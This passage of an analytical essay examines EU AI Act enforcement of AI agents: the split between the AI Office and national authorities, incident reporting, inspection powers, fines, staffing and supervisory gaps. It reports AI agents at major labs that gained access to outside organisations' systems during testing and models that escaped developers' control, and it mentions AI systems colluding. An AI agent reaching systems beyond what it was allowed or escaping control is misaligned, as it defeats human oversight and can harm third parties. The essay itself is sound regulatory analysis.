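One of these concerns serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A recruitment agent that unlawfully discriminates against women could therefore cause a serious incident. Normally, the provider of a high-risk system must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. Providers supervised by the AI Office have the same deadlines but report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the provider's home country. If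 the incident concerns fundamental rights, the AI Office must also inform the national bodies that protect them, because market surveillance authorities have this duty and it applies to the AI Office too. Article 75 does not specify which countries' bodies it must inform. An equality body in the country where the women applied could therefore hear of the case before the market surveillance authority there does.

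The AI Office must also notify the national authority concerned before it bans or restricts an agent on that country's market, or orders its withdrawal or recall. The authority cannot veto the decision, and the article sets no minimum notice period. When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist it. This partly addresses the Dutch concern about Brussels officials inspecting ministries and courts, since a national authority would at least be involved.

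Paragraph 2a applies when a national authority suspects a breach involving an agent it may not supervise. The authority can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and must send the request through its country's single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected breach, and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome.

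The AI Office has four months to decide whether to act, but no deadline for the investigation itself. If it declines, it gives the national authority its reasons, but the authority still cannot take over the case. The procedure therefore shows when the AI Office has chosen not to act, but does not solve the problem the Dutch government had raised. Article 75a also lets a national authority send a simpler request whenever it has "reason to suspect" a breach, but sets no deadline for answering it. An authority that wants a timely answer would do better to use paragraph 2a.

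### What the AI Office can do

For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, and Articles 75a to 75c add further rules. It can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it can use its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can request information informally or demand it by formal decision. It can also order a company to give access to an AI system, explain it, and keep relevant data. The power to make companies keep data could be important for agents, because an investigator may need records of each step to find out why an agent acted as it did.

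During an inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files. They must inform the national authority beforehand. If national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not demand information from the AI Office's file or review whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

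Under Article 75b, the AI Office can end a case without finding a breach if the company offers commitments, for example to remove a feature of its recruitment agent, and the Office makes them binding. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or false information.

Otherwise, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings before it decides. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company and order it to comply within a reasonable period. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that fines for breaching the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 75c sets the same maximum for breaches of any other applicable duty or of a binding commitment, though the maximum for prohibited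 practices is higher.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. The limit is 5 percent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for each day. If "average daily" also applies to turnover, as seems intended, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion would pay up to about €1.4 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any of these penalties. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the companies' names.

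## What enforcement since August 2026 shows about gaps

A gap in supervision can mean that no authority is competent for an agent. It can also mean that the competent authority lacks information somebody else holds, has no rules to enforce yet, or has too few staff to enforce them. Changing the supervisor would help with only some of these problems. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for GPAI models since 2 August 2026, so there is now some evidence about gaps. Nearly all of it comes from Brussels and concerns models, so it is limited evidence about national authorities.

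### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55, which contains their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model can therefore report a problem with the model directly to the AI Office, even though a national authority supervises the agent.

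Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the AI Office's requests were about these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented them in October as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the requests as more routine. He says the AI Office expected providers to have classified their models, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code of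 Practice or found another way to comply.

The two accounts probably describe different rounds of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She listed much the same topics in the Dublin speech that Euronews quoted five days later. But the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these incident requests to October. So Euronews seems to have been right that the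 AI Office was asking about the incidents, while Virkkunen was describing the general round.

Neither round amounts to a finding that a company broke the law. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

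### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to such work. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny relays both statements. If the official is right, the AI Office's power to enforce the Act in these cases depends on whether the agents affected the EU market, which probably explains why the Commission asked the companies where the incidents had affected the EU.

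The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement, because the AI Office has no need to wait for an escape if the duties apply from the first day of training. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

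Scannell's claim goes too far, since at least one duty begins before release. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. They add that the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, makes risk assessment a basis for deciding whether to develop a model as well as whether to release it. But the duty to notify does not require a provider to keep a model contained, and a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. No court has yet ruled on the question.

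Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. It can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. He told Soares that the office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure about its powers. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model before either happens.

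They may disagree less than it appears. Benifei's strongest examples, restriction and recall, concern models already on the market, and a regulator cannot recall a model that has not been sold. A related weakness, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and is using a different one. He would rather regulators clarify what they can require in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem.

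This is more about what the model rules cover than about who supervises. The exemption covers AI systems as well as models, so a national authority that tried to investigate an agent in testing would face the same objection. If Scannell's reading prevailed, no authority could use the Act against these tests. Lawmakers would have to change the exemption, because rewriting Article 75 again would not solve the problem.

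### Tool makers and agents that interact

National authorities supervise whatever the AI Office does not, so every agent on the market should have a supervisor, at least on paper. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the problem lies instead with the companies and interactions around the agent.

The makers of tools are one example. The travel assistant depends on a payment service and a hotel database, but supplying those tools does not in itself make the companies behind them providers of a model, providers of an AI system or deployers. If the database returns wrong prices and the assistant books a €900 room, the supervisor can ask why the start-up relied on that database, but has little power under the Act over the company that runs it. The written agreements under Article 25(4) must also cover suppliers of tools, but only for high-risk systems, and a travel assistant is not one. Other laws,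 such as those on payments or consumer protection, may apply to the tool maker.

This comes close to a true gap in competence, but even if the AI Office supervised every agent in the EU, it would have no more power over the hotel database than a national authority has now. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that tool makers can strongly influence what an agent does. However, a remedy would first have to give tool makers duties, and that could bring a lot of ordinary software under the Act.

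Interacting agents raise a different problem, because they can cause harm together even if none does anything wrong alone. Suppose travel assistants from several companies each reserve three refundable rooms for every customer and later cancel two. Together they could make a half-empty city look fully booked and push up prices. Every assistant has a supervisor, but perhaps no provider has breached a duty. The Code of Practice lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that model providers must consider, but a provider can hardly test its model against every agent that other companies build.

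A single supervisor could compare the records of all the assistants and notice a pattern that separate authorities might miss, but it would still need a rule to enforce.

### Harm that is hard to trace

Providers of high-risk systems and of GPAI models with systemic risk must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this link to be hard to establish for agents, because each company may hold only part of the evidence. A provider may therefore need another company's records to find out whether it must report.

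The rules for following up on a serious incident are also uneven. Both kinds of provider must investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement for a system's provider to report the results. The Code of Practice requires more structured reporting from providers of models with systemic risk. The Act expressly requires the competent authority to respond to an incident involving a high-risk system, for example with a recall, but the Commission can decide whether to intervene when the incident involves a model.

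Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that divided enforcement could delay intervention, and they propose pooling information centrally. The case for pooling is strong, because an authority that investigates a start-up's recruitment agent has to ask the AI Office for facts about the model, and an authority that suspects a breach by one of the AI Office's agents may wait four months for a reply. A single supervisor could demand the model's test results from the developer and the agent's logs from the start-up in the same week. But a shared database of incidents would provide much of the same benefit without changing who supervises which agents, and it would also help authorities notice problems between agents with different supervisors.

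Pooling only works if the information exists and companies hand it over. Experience since August suggests that this is the more immediate problem. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about another incident during testing, in May. Members of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on the Act, raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported. In these cases the AI Office already had sole competence for the models, and the companies, not national authorities, held the missing information.

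In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations therefore ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as computing power and evaluation results. This is a good argument for giving the AI Office more technical expertise, but not for having it supervise more agents, which would give it more declarations to check.

Putting all supervision in one institution also does not guarantee that its staff share what they know. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. Its DSA team supervises ChatGPT under that law, while its AI Office supervises OpenAI's models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers the link between these two teams the main remaining gap. She recommends that they connect their risk assessments and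 develop a shared risk matrix.

### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as recruitment agents, start on 2 December 2027. Those for systems in Annex I products, such as an agent in a medical device, start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to turn general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, into something a company can test. Gardhouse and colleagues expected them in the last quarter of 2026.

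Until then, national authorities can enforce two main sets of rules against the agents they supervise:

- **Prohibited practices.** Besides harmful manipulation, Article 5 bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work. An authority could act against an office agent that monitors employees' moods during video calls.
- **Transparency.** Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the travel assistant phones a hotel, the receptionist should learn that the caller is a machine.

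These rules leave out much of what could go wrong. If a start-up's recruitment agent discriminates against women in 2026, the market surveillance authority cannot yet enforce the high-risk duties. Equality and data protection law apply, but other bodies usually enforce them.

The delay also means that national authorities will probably make little use of the 30-day information route before December 2027, because it is limited to high-risk systems. The same applies to the incident reports that providers of those systems must send. Until then, nobody can properly test whether the AI Office and national authorities exchange information fast enough.

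Changing the supervisor would not make any of these duties apply sooner. Like a national authority, the AI Office can enforce only those system rules that already apply to the agents it supervises. But it can also enforce the duties for the model, which are already in force. For the next year, the AI Office will therefore be able to apply more rules to the same recruitment agent than a national authority can, though neither can enforce the high-risk duties.

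### Staff in Brussels and in the Member States

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 140, with over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. Uuk reports that the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in late September. The lower figure may reflect a different way of counting, so it doesn't show that the unit shrank. The team for the most technical work seems to have been about the same size after the summer's incidents as before.

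That is a small team to help assess the replies of more than 30 companies, follow up the incidents, and possibly support two formal proceedings. The whole Office grew by little more than 15 staff between late 2025 and June, compared with the 53 posts that the Commission thought its new tasks would need. The June figure predates those tasks, so some of the hiring may have come later. Benifei and Axel Voss, another member of the European Parliament, have both noticed the strain. Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

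Readiness in the Member States is harder to measure. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, although the deadline for designating authorities had passed in August 2025. This count is a poor measure of capacity, because a country can name a contact without hiring anybody, or have experienced inspectors without naming a contact. At least some governments had practical experience by 18 November, when, according to Uuk, they exchanged experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the European AI Board.

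However, requests under the four-month procedure have to go through a country's contact, so an authority in a country without one has no clear way to start the procedure when it suspects a problem with a model developer's agent.

Centralisation could ease the shortage of specialists, because 27 countries would not each need their own model evaluators, but every case would then depend on the same few dozen people. A less drastic option is to share experts through the Scientific Panel. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, market surveillance authorities can ask it to support their enforcement work, and the AI Office must process these requests in a timely manner. An authority could then investigate a start-up's agent without employing its own model evaluators. But most of the experts have university jobs, and the Commission needs them too. On 9 October, they held a special meeting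 on models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the Commission's page on the panel.
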